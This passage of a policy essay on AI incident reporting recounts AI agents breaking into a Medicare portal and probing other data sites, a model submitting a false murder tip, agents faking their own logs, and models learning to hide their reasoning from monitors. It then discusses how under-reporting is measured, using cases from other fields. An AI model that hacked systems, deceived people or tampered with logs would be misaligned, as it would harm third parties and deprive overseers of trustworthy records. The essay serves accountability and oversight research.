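They also identified three apparently unsuccessful attempts to hack public data providers: the University of New Mexico's digital library, a site called Data USA, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Shared targets, tactics and timing link the attempts on Data USA and the Australian institute to the swarm that OpenAI has acknowledged as its own. The evidence linking the New Mexico attempt to the swarm is weaker, and much of the earlier activity has no confirmed owner, so it cannot all be attributed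 to OpenAI's failure to monitor its agents. A week later, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, used the same records and a Portuguese web archive to find two more failed attempts, against the US Department of Education's civil rights data and Canada's national library and archives.

Searches like these work only where agents leave public traces, and an agent that uses a private scan or stays within the developer's own network leaves none. Lemieux and Abouzeid decline to estimate how often such incidents happen, because their record contains only incidents that someone observed and disclosed.

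A July test by the UK AI Security Institute gives a firmer figure because the number of runs is known. The institute deliberately gave internet access to agents built on two leading models, and counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. We can infer little from that rate about ordinary training, where tasks and permissions differ. But if even a very small fraction of that rate held across billions of runs, a developer would have a great many events to find.

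### The Medicare portal and the Philadelphia tip

Two incidents have unusually good public records of when they happened and when the developer found them.

| | Medicare portal (OpenAI) | Philadelphia tip (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | 19 June 2026 (18 June in the US) | 18 July 2026 |
| Detection | By 12 August | 28 September |
| Decision that it was reportable | Not public | Not public |
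| Notification | 10 September | 7 October |
| Occurrence to detection | Up to 54 days | 72 days |
| Detection to notification | At least 29 days | 9 days |

In the first case, OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public files, though OpenAI's review found no sign that it had read patient records. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident internally by 12 August but didn't write to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until 10 September. Information Age reconstructed these dates from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

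OpenAI attributed that delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, since searching billions of runs presumably produces many false alarms. But four weeks is a long time to leave a government agency with a security flaw that an agent has already exploited. If the incident had been reportable in California and the reporting period had started on 12 August, the deadline would have been 27 August. In New York, it could have been as early as 15 August.

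Neither law would have helped much. The incident injured nobody, so it almost certainly falls outside both definitions. Even if it had qualified, the developer would have reported it to a state agency in America, and the ordinary reporting duty doesn't require a developer to tell the organisation whose systems its model entered.

The notification then took time to reach anyone who could act on it. OpenAI emailed it to a public mailbox for security tips at 2.42 am, and staff at Services Australia first saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute didn't hear about it until nine days after the email. The Deputy Prime Minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the company sent the email, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety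 standards and criminal penalties*.

The government's first public account may also have been incomplete. Marles said the agents' dealings with three other Australian sites, including the health institute, appeared "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Transluce published evidence of an attempted hack on the institute at almost the same time. The documents tabled in November also describe a failed attempt to access the institute's non-public data.

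Australia's government ordered a rapid review and released the recommendations on 10 November. It called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. Piper Alderman reports that the review's 18 recommendations include considering mandatory, time-bound reports of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents caused by agents. Head Topics reports that the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, said new national standards will prescribe a proper way to notify the government. These measures could shorten the 29 days OpenAI took to report the incident after finding it, and would prevent a notice from being sent to a tip-off mailbox. They wouldn't shorten the 54 days before OpenAI found the incident unless the standards also required developers to look for such incidents.

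The Philadelphia case took longer to discover but was reported sooner once found. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. On a police page that collects information about unsolved murders, it submitted a made-up account of seeing someone near the scene. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Anthropic had instructed the model not to log in, open accounts, buy things, give out personal data or send anything destructive, but hadn't ruled out filling in forms. A monitor that looked only for breaches of those instructions might have missed the false tip.

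The police did not notice the tip either, because their system marked it as spam and it never reached an investigator. The department learned of it only when Anthropic called. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* quotes the department's complaint about a "two-month delay in detecting and reporting". Almost all of that delay came before detection, and Anthropic then took nine days to report the tip. If the tip had been a reportable incident, nine days would have met California's deadline but missed New York's, unless Anthropic needed most of that time to establish what had happened.

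### Late reports on medical devices

For decades, medical device manufacturers in the United States have had a reporting deadline that starts when they learn of a problem. They generally have 30 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration* (Everhart et al., 2025), a cross-sectional study in the BMJ, examined how often manufacturers met this deadline. It compared the date the manufacturer learned of each event with the date the FDA received the report, using about 4.4 million manufacturers' reports from September 2019 to December 2022.

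Manufacturers sent 71% of the reports on time. They sent 4.5% between 31 and 180 days after learning of the event, and 9.1% later still. The remaining 15.5% had missing or invalid dates, so the on-time share could be anywhere from 71%, if all of those were late, to about 86%, if none were. A small number of manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports, which suggests the regulator could fix much of the problem by pursuing a few companies.

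The FDA asks manufacturers when they learned of an event, but about one report in seven lacked a usable answer. AI regulators can expect similar gaps if they don't insist on dates.

The study measures only the time after the manufacturer knew, so it can't show how long a faulty device had been injuring patients before anyone told the company. It also leaves out events that nobody reported. The same method would have counted 29 of the 83 days in the Australian AI case and 9 of the 81 in the Philadelphia one. Patients and hospitals also often notice when a device fails and complain to the manufacturer, which is help that AI developers mostly lack.

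### Whether developers should have to look

A reporting deadline that starts at discovery can reward a developer for not looking for events. Suppose two developers each have 20 reportable events in a year. One reviews nearly all its agents' runs, finds 18 of the events and reports them. The other reviews very few runs, finds two events and reports both. Both have obeyed the law, but the careful developer has nine times as much paperwork and looks nine times as dangerous. New York's "reasonable belief" test would cover a developer that ignored evidence it already had, but not one that never gathered any.

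Developers have other reasons to look for incidents. They want to know whether their models work as intended, and an outsider may find an incident first. OpenAI and Anthropic both searched their old records and disclosed embarrassing results, though no American law required it. But both published after the Hugging Face breach had drawn attention to the problem, and probably not every developer would search as hard without such an event.

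If the reporting deadline ran from the date of the event, developers would no longer benefit from failing to notice incidents, but they could miss the deadline before learning of the event. Under a 15-day limit of this kind, OpenAI would have been in breach over the Medicare portal by 4 July, weeks before it knew that anything had happened. A developer that found an old incident would also have to admit a violation in order to report it, and might choose not to.

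American rules on health records offer a better model. They treat a data breach as discovered on the first day that the organisation knew about it, or would have known "by exercising reasonable diligence". An AI law could borrow this test and still give honest developers time to investigate. But nobody has settled what reasonable diligence means for a company with billions of agent runs, so the law or the regulator would have to specify what monitoring is required.

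At a minimum, developers need to keep logs of what their agents do. OpenAI could find the June intrusion in August because it still had those logs. If it had deleted them after 30 days, the search would have found nothing, and Services Australia might never have heard about the flaw. The logs also need protection from the agents, since METR found that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had faked parts of theirs. Hoefer notes that the federal practices of October 2026 include keeping tamper-resistant logs and reconstructing what agents did, but these practices are voluntary.

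A duty to review the logs is harder to write. New York's law comes closest to imposing one, because it requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers incident response. But each developer decides what its framework promises, which could be very little monitoring. A fixed quota, such as reviewing 20% of runs, would be easier to enforce but might encourage developers to pick the runs least likely to reveal a problem. Reviewing every run would be expensive, though developers can use other AI models for much of it.

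Penalising developers for bad findings could also make models harder to monitor. Lemieux and Abouzeid point to experiments in which models penalised for what they wrote in their visible reasoning went on to produce reasoning that was harder to monitor. If regulators treated a clean transcript as proof of safety, developers would have a reason to train models to write clean transcripts. A monitoring duty should therefore penalise developers for failing to look for problems or for hiding what they find, not for the number of problems they find.

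A rule could require developers to state in each periodic report what share of runs they reviewed, how they chose those runs, and how long they keep the logs. "No incidents" would be stronger evidence from a developer that had reviewed 90% of its runs than from one that had reviewed 2%. Large developers in California and New York already have to send the state regular summaries of their risks from internal use, so adding a few lines on monitoring would take little extra work.

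## Under-reporting and how it is measured

If a developer states how many of its agents' runs it reviewed, the regulator learns how much it checked, but not how many reportable events its reports omit. Estimating that number requires other evidence, such as another organisation's record of the same events, the raw files behind the reports, or a separate search. Researchers in other fields have made such comparisons for decades, and their estimates of the share missing range from under a tenth to more than nine-tenths.

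### Matching reports to a second record

Record matching starts with a list, such as insurance claims, that someone else keeps for another purpose. The researcher picks out the cases that the rules required someone to report, looks for each one among the reports, and calculates the share found.

Since January 2015, American employers have had to report any amputation at work to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, within 24 hours. The Massachusetts health department searched workers' compensation claims for the most serious amputations and found 120. Employers had reported only 38 of them (32%) to OSHA, according to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *OSHA Needs to Improve the Guidance for Its Fatality and Severe Injury Reporting Program* (2018).

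Comparing the totals of two lists is much easier than comparing their individual entries, but it can mislead. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* (Gjertsen, Lund and Wergeland, 2022) describes two Norwegian registers of tuberculosis deaths whose totals for 1977 to 1989 agreed well. When researchers compared individual deaths, they found that about a third were missing from the mortality register and a similar number were in it by mistake, so the two errors cancelled out in the total.

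The record used to check for under-reporting usually has gaps too. *Comparison of hospital episodes with ‘drug‐induced’ disorders* (Barrow, Waller and Wise, 2006) compared British doctors' reports of suspected drug reactions with hospital records for 1996 to 2000. Across 20 types of reaction, the number of reports ranged from 0% to 130% of the number of hospital cases. A figure above 100% suggests that doctors reported cases that the hospital records omitted or listed as something else.

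For AI incidents, the two lists would also have to count events the same way, which would be hard for episodes like the one on DseWiki.

### Re-auditing the source files

In a re-audit, an auditor returns to the files from which the reporter compiled its figures. The auditor draws a random sample, decides under the official rules which files describe a reportable event, and checks whether each of those events was reported. Unlike a match, a re-audit can also show where a case dropped out and why.

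Suppose an auditor samples 1,000 runs from a developer's logs and finds ten that contain a reportable event, six of which the developer reported. The best estimate of completeness is 60%, but with only ten events the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly nine-tenths. The auditor might have to read tens of thousands of runs to get a precise estimate. Police inspectors can use smaller samples because a large share of the calls they review describe crimes.

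A re-audit also can't find events that left no record. If a police officer never wrote down what a victim said, the inspector has nothing to check. AI developers' logs could be better evidence here because, if intact, they may record events that nobody at the company noticed.

### Capture-recapture

Neither of these methods counts events that are missing from both the reports and the other record. Capture-recapture estimates that number too. The Danish biologist Carl Georg Johannes Petersen first tried it in the 1890s, to find out how many plaice lived in a fjord. The usual procedure is to catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch some more. If a tenth of the second catch carries marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish. For two lists of incidents, the formula is

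N = n1 × n2 / m

where n1 and n2 are the numbers on each list, m is the number on both, and N is the estimated total.

Suppose a developer's scan finds 30 incidents, an outside scan finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. The developer's scan found 12 of the outside scan's 20, or 60%. If its 30 incidents are also 60% of all incidents, the total is 50 (30 × 20 / 12). The two scans together found 38 different incidents (30 + 20 − 12), which leaves an estimated 12 that neither found. With numbers this small, chance alone could make the estimate wrong by about a dozen either way.

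The formula works only if both lists cover the same kind of event over the same period, every listed event really happened, and the analyst correctly matches the events that appear on both. If the analyst fails to match three of the 12 shared incidents, the estimate rises from 50 to 67. The two lists must also be independent, meaning that incidents on one are no more likely than the rest to be on the other.

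Independence is the hardest condition to meet, because some incidents are easier for everyone to find. Suppose there were really 70 incidents, of which 20 were conspicuous and 50 were quiet:

| | True number | Developer finds | Outsider finds | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Quiet | 50 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 20 | 12 |

The totals are the same as before, so the formula again gives 50, but the true number is 70 and the developer's list is only 43% complete. The conspicuous incidents inflate the overlap, which makes both scans look more thorough than they are. An analyst who can tell the two kinds of incident apart can apply the formula to each separately and get the right answer (20 + 50). The estimate still excludes incidents that neither scan could have found.

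The estimate could instead be too high if the developer searched mainly its internal network and the outsider searched only public websites, because few incidents would then be on both lists.

Gjertsen and colleagues were able to test the method against a fuller count. Norway's labour inspectorate had registered 171 deaths from work injuries between 2000 and 2003, the national mortality register had 141, and 98 deaths were in both. The formula gives an estimate of 246 deaths in total. Gjertsen and colleagues then added two registers of compensation payments, and the four registers together also contained 246 deaths. The match is encouraging but may be partly luck. Some deaths could be missing from all four registers, and the same formula gave 265 when they paired the inspectorate's list with the public compensation register.

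In 2026, the AI developers' own disclosures and the traces that outsiders found were close to being two such lists, but they weren't independent. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller's search, for example, started from agent activity that was already public, so it was bound to be biased towards the same swarm. An estimate from those lists would probably be too low.

### Injuries in American workplaces

The official count of American workplace injuries comes from an annual Bureau of Labor Statistics survey, which employers complete from their injury logs. *How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness is Missed* (Rosenman, Kalush and colleagues, 2006) matched the survey's Michigan cases for 1999 to 2001 with workers' compensation claims, person by person. The match covered only injuries and illnesses that kept someone off work for more than seven days, because compensation records of shorter absences were incomplete.

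After weighting for sample size, the survey showed 30,800 such cases a year. Compensation claims added another 48,579, so the survey had missed 61% of the known cases. Capture-recapture added an estimated 15,654 that were in neither source, which brought the total to about 95,000 and the share missed by the survey to 68%.

The simple formula gives about 140,000 for the Michigan totals. Rosenman and colleagues got 95,000 because they made separate estimates for different injuries and workplaces and added them. Splitting the data raised the total in the invented AI example and lowered it in Michigan, so an estimate of unseen cases can depend heavily on how the analyst divides up the lists. The 61% doesn't depend on this choice, but it does depend on how well records were matched between the lists. Matching was difficult because 90% of the survey's records had no Social Security number and the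 same person might be Robert on one list and Bob on the other. The researchers counted doubtful pairs as matches, which would make the survey look more complete than it was.

Later work suggests that the Michigan estimate is near the top of the range. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' own review, *Examining the completeness of occupational injury and illness data* (Wiatrowski, 2014), reports estimates that 20% to 70% of cases are missing, depending on the state and method, and notes that some researchers thought the gap was small. The Bureau's *Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses Data Quality Research* reports that the survey captured around 70% of eligible claims in Washington State.

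Some of the variation comes from differences between the two systems' rules. An injury from horseplay belongs in the injury log but might not earn compensation, while an injury from making lunch doesn't belong in the log but might earn compensation in some states. The survey also tends to miss cases from late in the year, which employers may not have logged when it begins. Interviews suggested that some employers followed compensation rules when filling in their injury logs, which would make the two lists too similar and a capture-recapture estimate too low.

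The bureau has concluded that its survey misses some cases, but it has not determined how many or the main reason. Its latest release, for 2025, still counts the cases employers report.

Severe injuries aren't reliably reported any better than others. Besides the Massachusetts result, the inspector general cites a 2016 estimate by OSHA's former head that employers fail to report perhaps half or more of them. Many small and medium-sized firms didn't know about the rule. The inspector general also surveyed the states that run their own safety programmes. One estimated that less than 25% of severe injuries went unreported and another estimated about half, but only nine of the 26 states answered.

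OSHA also requires many workplaces to send in a yearly injury total, and missing returns are easier to count. The Government Accountability Office's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2021) used census data to estimate how many workplaces had to file, and found that only 35% of them did for 2016 and 46% for 2018. OSHA then tripled its reminder postcards and increased its citations for not filing from 95 in 2019 to 369 in 2022, and more workplaces now file. An AI regulator with a register of developers could check for missing returns in minutes, but the returns it receives may still omit events.

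### Reactions to medicines

The gap is much larger for harmful reactions to medicines, which doctors and others report to national safety schemes. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) collected 37 studies from 12 countries. In each, researchers had looked intensively for reactions, for instance in hospitals or general practice, and the reviewers compared these findings with the reports the scheme had received. In the median study, 94% of reactions had not been reported, and the middle half of the results ranged from 82% to 98%.

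If 82% of reactions go unreported, between five and six occur for each one reported, but if 98% go unreported, 50 do. A regulator therefore can't multiply the number of reports by a standard factor to get the true number.

In some settings, serious reactions were reported more often. In the general practice studies that made the comparison, median under-reporting was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In hospitals, it was still 95% for serious reactions. Another 19 studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs had a median of 85%. Barrow and colleagues found that deaths were better reported than other hospital cases, but only 7% of deaths from one type of reaction were reported.

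The 94% includes reactions that doctors could lawfully leave unreported, because most of these schemes are voluntary for doctors and some don't ask for every reaction. Britain's regulator, for example, asks only for serious reactions to well-established medicines. The review is also 20 years old, and many schemes have since made online reporting easier and started accepting reports from patients. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, still call under-reporting a major limitation, but they looked at its causes and didn't recalculate the rate.

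### Crimes reported to the police

In 2014 Her Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary (HMIC), which inspects police forces in England and Wales, examined over 8,000 reports of crime that the public had made between November 2012 and October 2013 to check whether the police had recorded them as crimes. HMIC's *Victims let down by poor crime-recording* reports that the police had failed to record 19%, equivalent to more than 800,000 crimes a year.

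The worst results were for serious offences. The Independent's *Police failing to record quarter of all sexual offences, says watchdog* reported that the police had not recorded 33% of violent crimes and 26% of sexual offences. The police had also wrongly cancelled the records of more than 200 rapes.

These figures cover only crimes that someone reported to the police. Full Fact's *Do a quarter of sexual offences go unrecorded?* noted that the national crime survey, which asks people whether they have been victims, estimated about ten times as many sexual offences as the police recorded. The survey can also test police recording, because it asks victims whether they told the police. The Police Foundation's *Crime is up* (2018) explains how statisticians use the answers to estimate how many crimes were reported and compare that estimate with the number recorded.

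The inspectorate reinspected the forces over the following years, and its estimate of the share of reported crimes that police recorded rose from about 81% in 2014 to about 92% in its inspections of 2021 and 2022. In the letter *Review of the quality of police recorded crime statistics*, Humpherson (2024), the head of the Office for Statistics Regulation, describes "significant improvements" since 2014 and greater confidence in the data.

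It is hard to say how much of this improvement the inspections caused. Chief constables were under other pressures too, because the statistics had lost their official quality mark in 2014 over doubts about police recording (Office for Statistics Regulation, *OSR launches review of the quality of police recorded crime statistics*). The inspectorate also visited every force, so there are no uninspected forces for comparison. Progress was uneven, and in 2020 the inspectorate found that Greater Manchester Police had failed to record about 80,000 crimes in a year, more than a fifth of those reported, and had got worse since its previous inspection. Still, the 11-point rise is good evidence that inspection helped, because it came after inspectors had told forces which crimes they were missing and had promised to return.

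Better recording made the crime figures harder to interpret. If completeness rises from 81% to 92% and crime doesn't change, recorded crime still goes up by about 14%. Before the inspection was finished, the UK government had warned that more accurate recording might have this effect. Victims' willingness to come forward also changed, as did the counting rules. In 2023, the Home Office told forces to record only the most serious offence in some cases involving several offences. The crime survey doesn't resolve this uncertainty, because falling response rates have affected its quality. Ten years after the first inspection, the Office for Statistics Regulation's *The quality of police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales* (2024) was still asking statisticians to establish why the two sources had diverged.

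### Fish catches

Governments report their countries' fish catches to the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), whose figures show the world's marine catch peaking at 86 million tonnes in 1996. In *Catch reconstructions reveal that global marine fisheries catches are higher than reported and declining*, Pauly and Zeller (2016) estimated the peak at 130 million tonnes. They also found that catches had since fallen roughly three times as fast as the official figures showed.

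Pauly and Zeller had to estimate unreported catches because nobody keeps a second list of individual catches to match against the reported ones. With a large network of local researchers, they identified the kinds of fishing each country's reported catch left out, such as subsistence and recreational fishing, illegal catches, and fish thrown back dead. They looked for local studies that measured the missing catch in some years, filled in the years between, and added the result to the reported figure. This method can reveal large omissions, but the total depends on many assumptions about years and places that nobody measured.

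The FAO replied that its database isn't supposed to include discarded fish, and it doubted the steeper decline. It has a point about discards, because a government that leaves them out has followed the instructions. That part of the difference is a coverage gap, whereas the uncounted catch of a village fishery is under-reporting. The 130 million tonnes is therefore a better estimate of how much fish was killed than of how much governments under-reported.

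Pauly and Zeller later argued that improvements in reporting had distorted the trend. When a country starts to count a fishery it used to ignore, its reported catch rises even if its boats catch no more. Few governments revise their figures for earlier years, so a real decline can look like stability. Researchers still disagree about the size of the decline.

### Severity, visibility and cost

| | Estimated share missing | Are serious cases better reported? | Who else may have a record | Who bears the cost of reporting |
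|---|---|---|---|---|
| US workplace injuries | 61% of longer absences in Michigan; about 30% of eligible claims in Washington | Not reliably | Insurers, hospitals | Employer |
| Drug reactions | 94% in the median study | In general practice, but not clearly in hospitals | Hospitals, patients | Doctor |
| Crimes reported to police | 19% in 2014; about 8% by 2022 | No, violent crime was worse in 2014 | Victims | Police force |
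| Fish catches | About a third, if the reconstruction is right | Large commercial catches are | Often nobody | Government |

The percentages can't be ranked against each other, because the police figure leaves out crimes that victims never reported and the fish figure includes discards. But they do show that serious events can go unreported. Even deaths are missed. A 1987 review found that the official American survey missed half of sudden deaths at work, and Norway's labour inspectorate had only 70% of the deaths that Gjertsen and colleagues identified. The inspectorate tended to miss deaths in road accidents, health services and the military, where a labour inspector might not expect to be called.

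It seems to matter more whether someone other than the reporter creates a record, and whether anyone then checks it. After the 1987 review, the Bureau of Labor Statistics began to build its count of workplace deaths from death certificates, police statements, coroners' reports and news stories, averaging four documents per death. Wiatrowski says the count is now highly regarded as complete. But there were fewer than 5,000 deaths a year, and the bureau concluded that doing the same for millions of injuries would cost too much.

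In all four fields, the reporter does the work and others get most of the benefit. A doctor who spends 20 minutes on a form helps future patients, and a police force that records more crimes gets a heavier workload and worse statistics. Injured workers may get money from a claim, but some may fear losing their jobs if they report. *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* used capture-recapture to estimate that 22.6% of injuries to workers in insecure jobs were on neither of two national lists, compared with 15% for those in standard jobs.

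AI incidents combine some of the worst problems of these fields. The developer bears the burden of reporting, and often no one else has a record, since even victims may not notice the harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) recommends separate reporting channels for the groups likely to know about incidents, partly because one group may know of events that another hasn't reported. It also warns that existing public AI incident databases often lack the details needed to learn from an incident, so they would make a poor second list to compare reports against.

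### What a low incident count can show

A count of true reports gives a minimum number of incidents. If a developer correctly reports four different incidents, at least four occurred. What else the count can show depends on how complete the reports are.

Suppose each reportable event has a 60% chance of reaching the regulator. A developer with three events then has about a 6% chance of reporting none (0.4³), so an empty return is reasonable evidence that there were few events. If each event instead has a 6% chance of being reported, as in the median drug study, a developer with 50 events has almost the same chance of an empty return (0.94⁵⁰, or about 5%). Both calculations assume that each event is reported or missed independently. If the developer has decided to report nothing, the regulator can't infer anything about the number of events from an empty return.

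The same problem affects comparisons between developers and between years. A count may rise because models are getting more dangerous, because monitoring is getting better, or for both reasons at once, as can happen with recorded crime.

California's first public summary will probably contain few incidents. A low number would be fairly reassuring for the categories that require death or injury, because hospitals, coroners and the press would probably know about many such events, although they might not connect them with an AI model. It would be much less reassuring for models that deceive their developer, since only the developer is likely to have seen the evidence. Reports from the public and from employees are the state's best chance of a second list to compare with developers' reports, though the state doesn't have to review the reports from the public.

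## False and misleading figures

What a regulator can infer from a count of reports depends on the reports being true. Suppose a developer's agent breaks into three companies' servers and copies customer files. If the developer knows this but reports only one break-in, it has reported a false value. If it reports all three break-ins and says that staff shut the agent down within an hour, every word may be true, but it has left out the copied files. That is a material omission, meaning one that would change a reasonable reader's judgement. If the developer reports one break-in because its logs show only one, it has made an honest error.

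A false figure looks the same on the form whether the developer lied or made an honest error, because the form doesn't record what the developer knew. An omission is even harder to spot because there is no wrong figure to check. With a single report, a regulator usually needs internal company records, such as a log or an email, to tell these cases apart.

A large number of reports can help reveal dishonesty, because honest errors often fall in both directions while dishonest ones favour the reporter. Poor instruments should make some pollution readings too high and others too low. If nearly all the wrong readings are too low, and they cluster on days when a low reading earns a reward, poor instruments are an unlikely explanation. But a badly calibrated sensor can also read low every day, so the direction of the errors alone doesn't prove dishonesty.

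### Soviet whaling

Soviet whaling is a rare case in which researchers later obtained the country's own true figures. A 1946 convention required whaling countries to report the number, species, sex, length and location of the whales they caught. *Too Much Is Never Enough*, a 2014 study by Ivashchenko and Clapham, compared the Soviet returns with formerly secret industry reports and interviews with former whalers and scientists. It found that the Soviet fleets had killed roughly 532,500 whales but reported about 355,400, omitting a third of the catch.

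| Species and ocean | Reported | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback, Antarctic | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Southern right, Antarctic | 4 | 3,368 |
| Sperm, North Pacific | 132,505 | 157,680 |
| Fin, Antarctic | 52,931 | 44,960 |
| Sei, North Pacific | 11,363 | 7,698 |

The Soviet Union also reported some whales that its fleets hadn't caught. Counted species by species, its returns left out about 190,000 whales and added about 13,000. Nobody is sure why it reported the extra whales, but Ivashchenko and Clapham suggest that officials may have needed the number of whales to match the quantity of whale products.

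The false details also misled regulators. In the North Pacific, the fleets killed large numbers of undersized female sperm whales but reported mostly males. The International Whaling Commission concluded that whalers were taking too many males, and lowered the minimum length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres to encourage them to hunt the smaller females, which the fleets had already depleted.

Soviet whaling fleets kept much more accurate records for Moscow than they sent abroad, because crews earned bonuses for meeting production targets. In a 1966 report, inspectors recorded that one fleet had caught 4,391 of its 6,006 whales in violation of the rules. A dishonest reporter often needs accurate figures to run its own operations, so the evidence may exist even if the regulator can't see it. Outsiders saw the Soviet records only after the Cold War. Many people at the International Whaling Commission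 had known that the Soviet Union was whaling illegally, but probably not on what scale. *Soviet illegal whaling* (Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, 2011) reports that illegal catches continued even after international observers were placed on the factory ships in 1972.

### Bunching just below a threshold

When a reward depends on staying under a limit, a reporter gains most by altering the figures that are slightly over it. A single pollution reading of 149 under a limit of 150 is unremarkable, but suppose a city reports 60 days with readings between 140 and 150 and only 12 between 150 and 160. The weather does not depend on the limit, so the two bands should contain similar numbers of days. Chance alone would produce such a lopsided split less than once in ten million times.

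The pattern could be the result of someone moving 24 readings from the upper band to the lower, because each band would otherwise have had 36. Investigators can use the test to estimate roughly how many readings may be false, but not to identify which ones. The result is a good reason to investigate the city, but it isn't enough evidence to convict anyone.

China gave its cities a reward of this kind. The central government graded them partly on their number of "blue-sky days", when an index of air pollution stayed within 100, and the grades affected officials' chances of promotion. Between 2006 and 2010, a city with automated monitoring systems scored 20 points if more than 85% of days qualified and none if fewer than 30% did. In between, its score was

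20 × (p − 30%) / 55%

where p is the share of blue-sky days. Each extra day was worth about a tenth of a point. Over the decade to 2010, the average city reported 84.6% blue-sky days, almost exactly the target.

Ghanem and Zhang (2014), in *Effortless Perfection*, tested the daily air pollution figures that 113 Chinese cities reported between 2001 and 2010. They focused on PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres wide, because it was usually the pollutant that kept a day from qualifying as a "blue-sky day". In about half the cities, the number of readings dropped suspiciously at the cut-off. Their December 2013 working paper counts 61 cities with a statistically significant drop and 50 without. Only five or six would be expected to show one by chance.

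They had to rule out two innocent explanations. The formula that turns concentrations into the index can create a jump in honest data, so they obtained the confidential concentrations and tested those. Cities could also have actually cut pollution by closing factories for a few days. That would produce more readings below the limit, but it shouldn't produce a sharp break there, because officials can't control the air precisely enough to get 149 rather than 151. Sulphur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide, which rarely decided whether a day counted, showed no similar pattern, and I would be much less confident in the result without that comparison.

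Ghanem and Zhang also compared pairs of cities with similar weather and visibility. The anomalies were more likely on clear days with little wind, when a low reading would look plausible.

A bunching test misses manipulation that leaves no break in the distribution. If a city subtracted the same amount from every reading, the whole distribution would shift and stay smooth. Cities could also leave out bad readings rather than change them, since the rules required only 12 hours of valid PM10 measurements a day and officials could blame the equipment for the missing hours. Bad readings may also be left out in the United States. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, found that a monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on pollution-alert days. The study covered more than 1,300 monitors and found clusters with similar behaviour in 14 metropolitan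 areas.

AI laws contain thresholds too. A company could claim that it trained a model with slightly fewer than 10²⁶ operations, or that its revenue was just under $500 million. Only a handful of companies train models near the computing threshold, so a regulator would have far too few figures to test for bunching just below it. A better check would be to compare a developer's claim about computing power with its chips and electricity use.

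### Comparison with a physical measurement

In 2012 China began connecting its air-quality stations to a system that sent readings to the central government in real time, so local officials no longer compiled the figures first. The PM10 instruments didn't change. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compares readings from 654 stations in 123 cities just before and just after the exact date each city switched.

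Reported PM10 rose immediately after automation by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre. This was 35% of the average after automation, and an even larger share of the earlier reported figures. Satellite measurements of haze and readings from American consulates in five cities didn't change at the switch, so the increase apparently came from a change in reporting rather than dirtier air.

Greenstone and colleagues found an even larger jump, of 57 micrograms, in the 84 cities that switched on the deadline itself, which suggests that the rise didn't come from cities switching early on a convenient date. They also found that the rise couldn't be explained by the new system's requirement of 20 hours of valid readings a day, up from 12. Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, reproduced the results and found that they still held with other ways of handling the weather data. They found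 a slight jump in the satellite data for one subsample, but it was too small to matter.

The size of the manipulation is less certain than its existence. In the 2020 working paper, the average increase across 74 cities with adequate data was 28.9 micrograms, but it falls to 17.1 if the more precise estimates get more weight. The increase was statistically clear in 33 of the cities, so underreporting was widespread, though probably not universal. It tended to be worse in poorer and more polluted cities.

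Automation made it harder to change the figures, so some officials tampered with the instruments instead. Caixin Global's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017) describes the arrest of five environmental officials in Xi'an for offences that included stuffing cotton yarn into air-quality detectors. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) reports that local officials sometimes removed the stuffing if the readings fell suspiciously low.

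In 2016 China's central government transferred the pollution monitoring stations to six private firms. Fisman and colleagues found that cities then became much more likely to give other contracts to the firm that ran their stations. After these contracts, the stations reported less pollution, but satellite readings didn't fall. That looks like collusion, but Yang (2026), discussing the working paper, points out that the satellite data cover squares about 10 kilometres wide. If a city moved a polluting business from beside a station to a few kilometres away, pollution at the station would really fall while the satellite reading stayed the same. A city might also hire the firm simply because it was already working nearby. Yang does describe a clear case of tampering in Linfen in 2018, when people blocked inlets and sprayed water on sensors. Police detained 16 people, including staff of the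 private operator.

Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared official GDP, the value of what a country produces, with satellite measurements of light at night. Larger economies generally produce more light, and governments can't easily fake it. For the same percentage increase in light, autocracies reported a larger percentage increase in GDP than democracies did. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so true growth of 2% would be reported as 2.7%.

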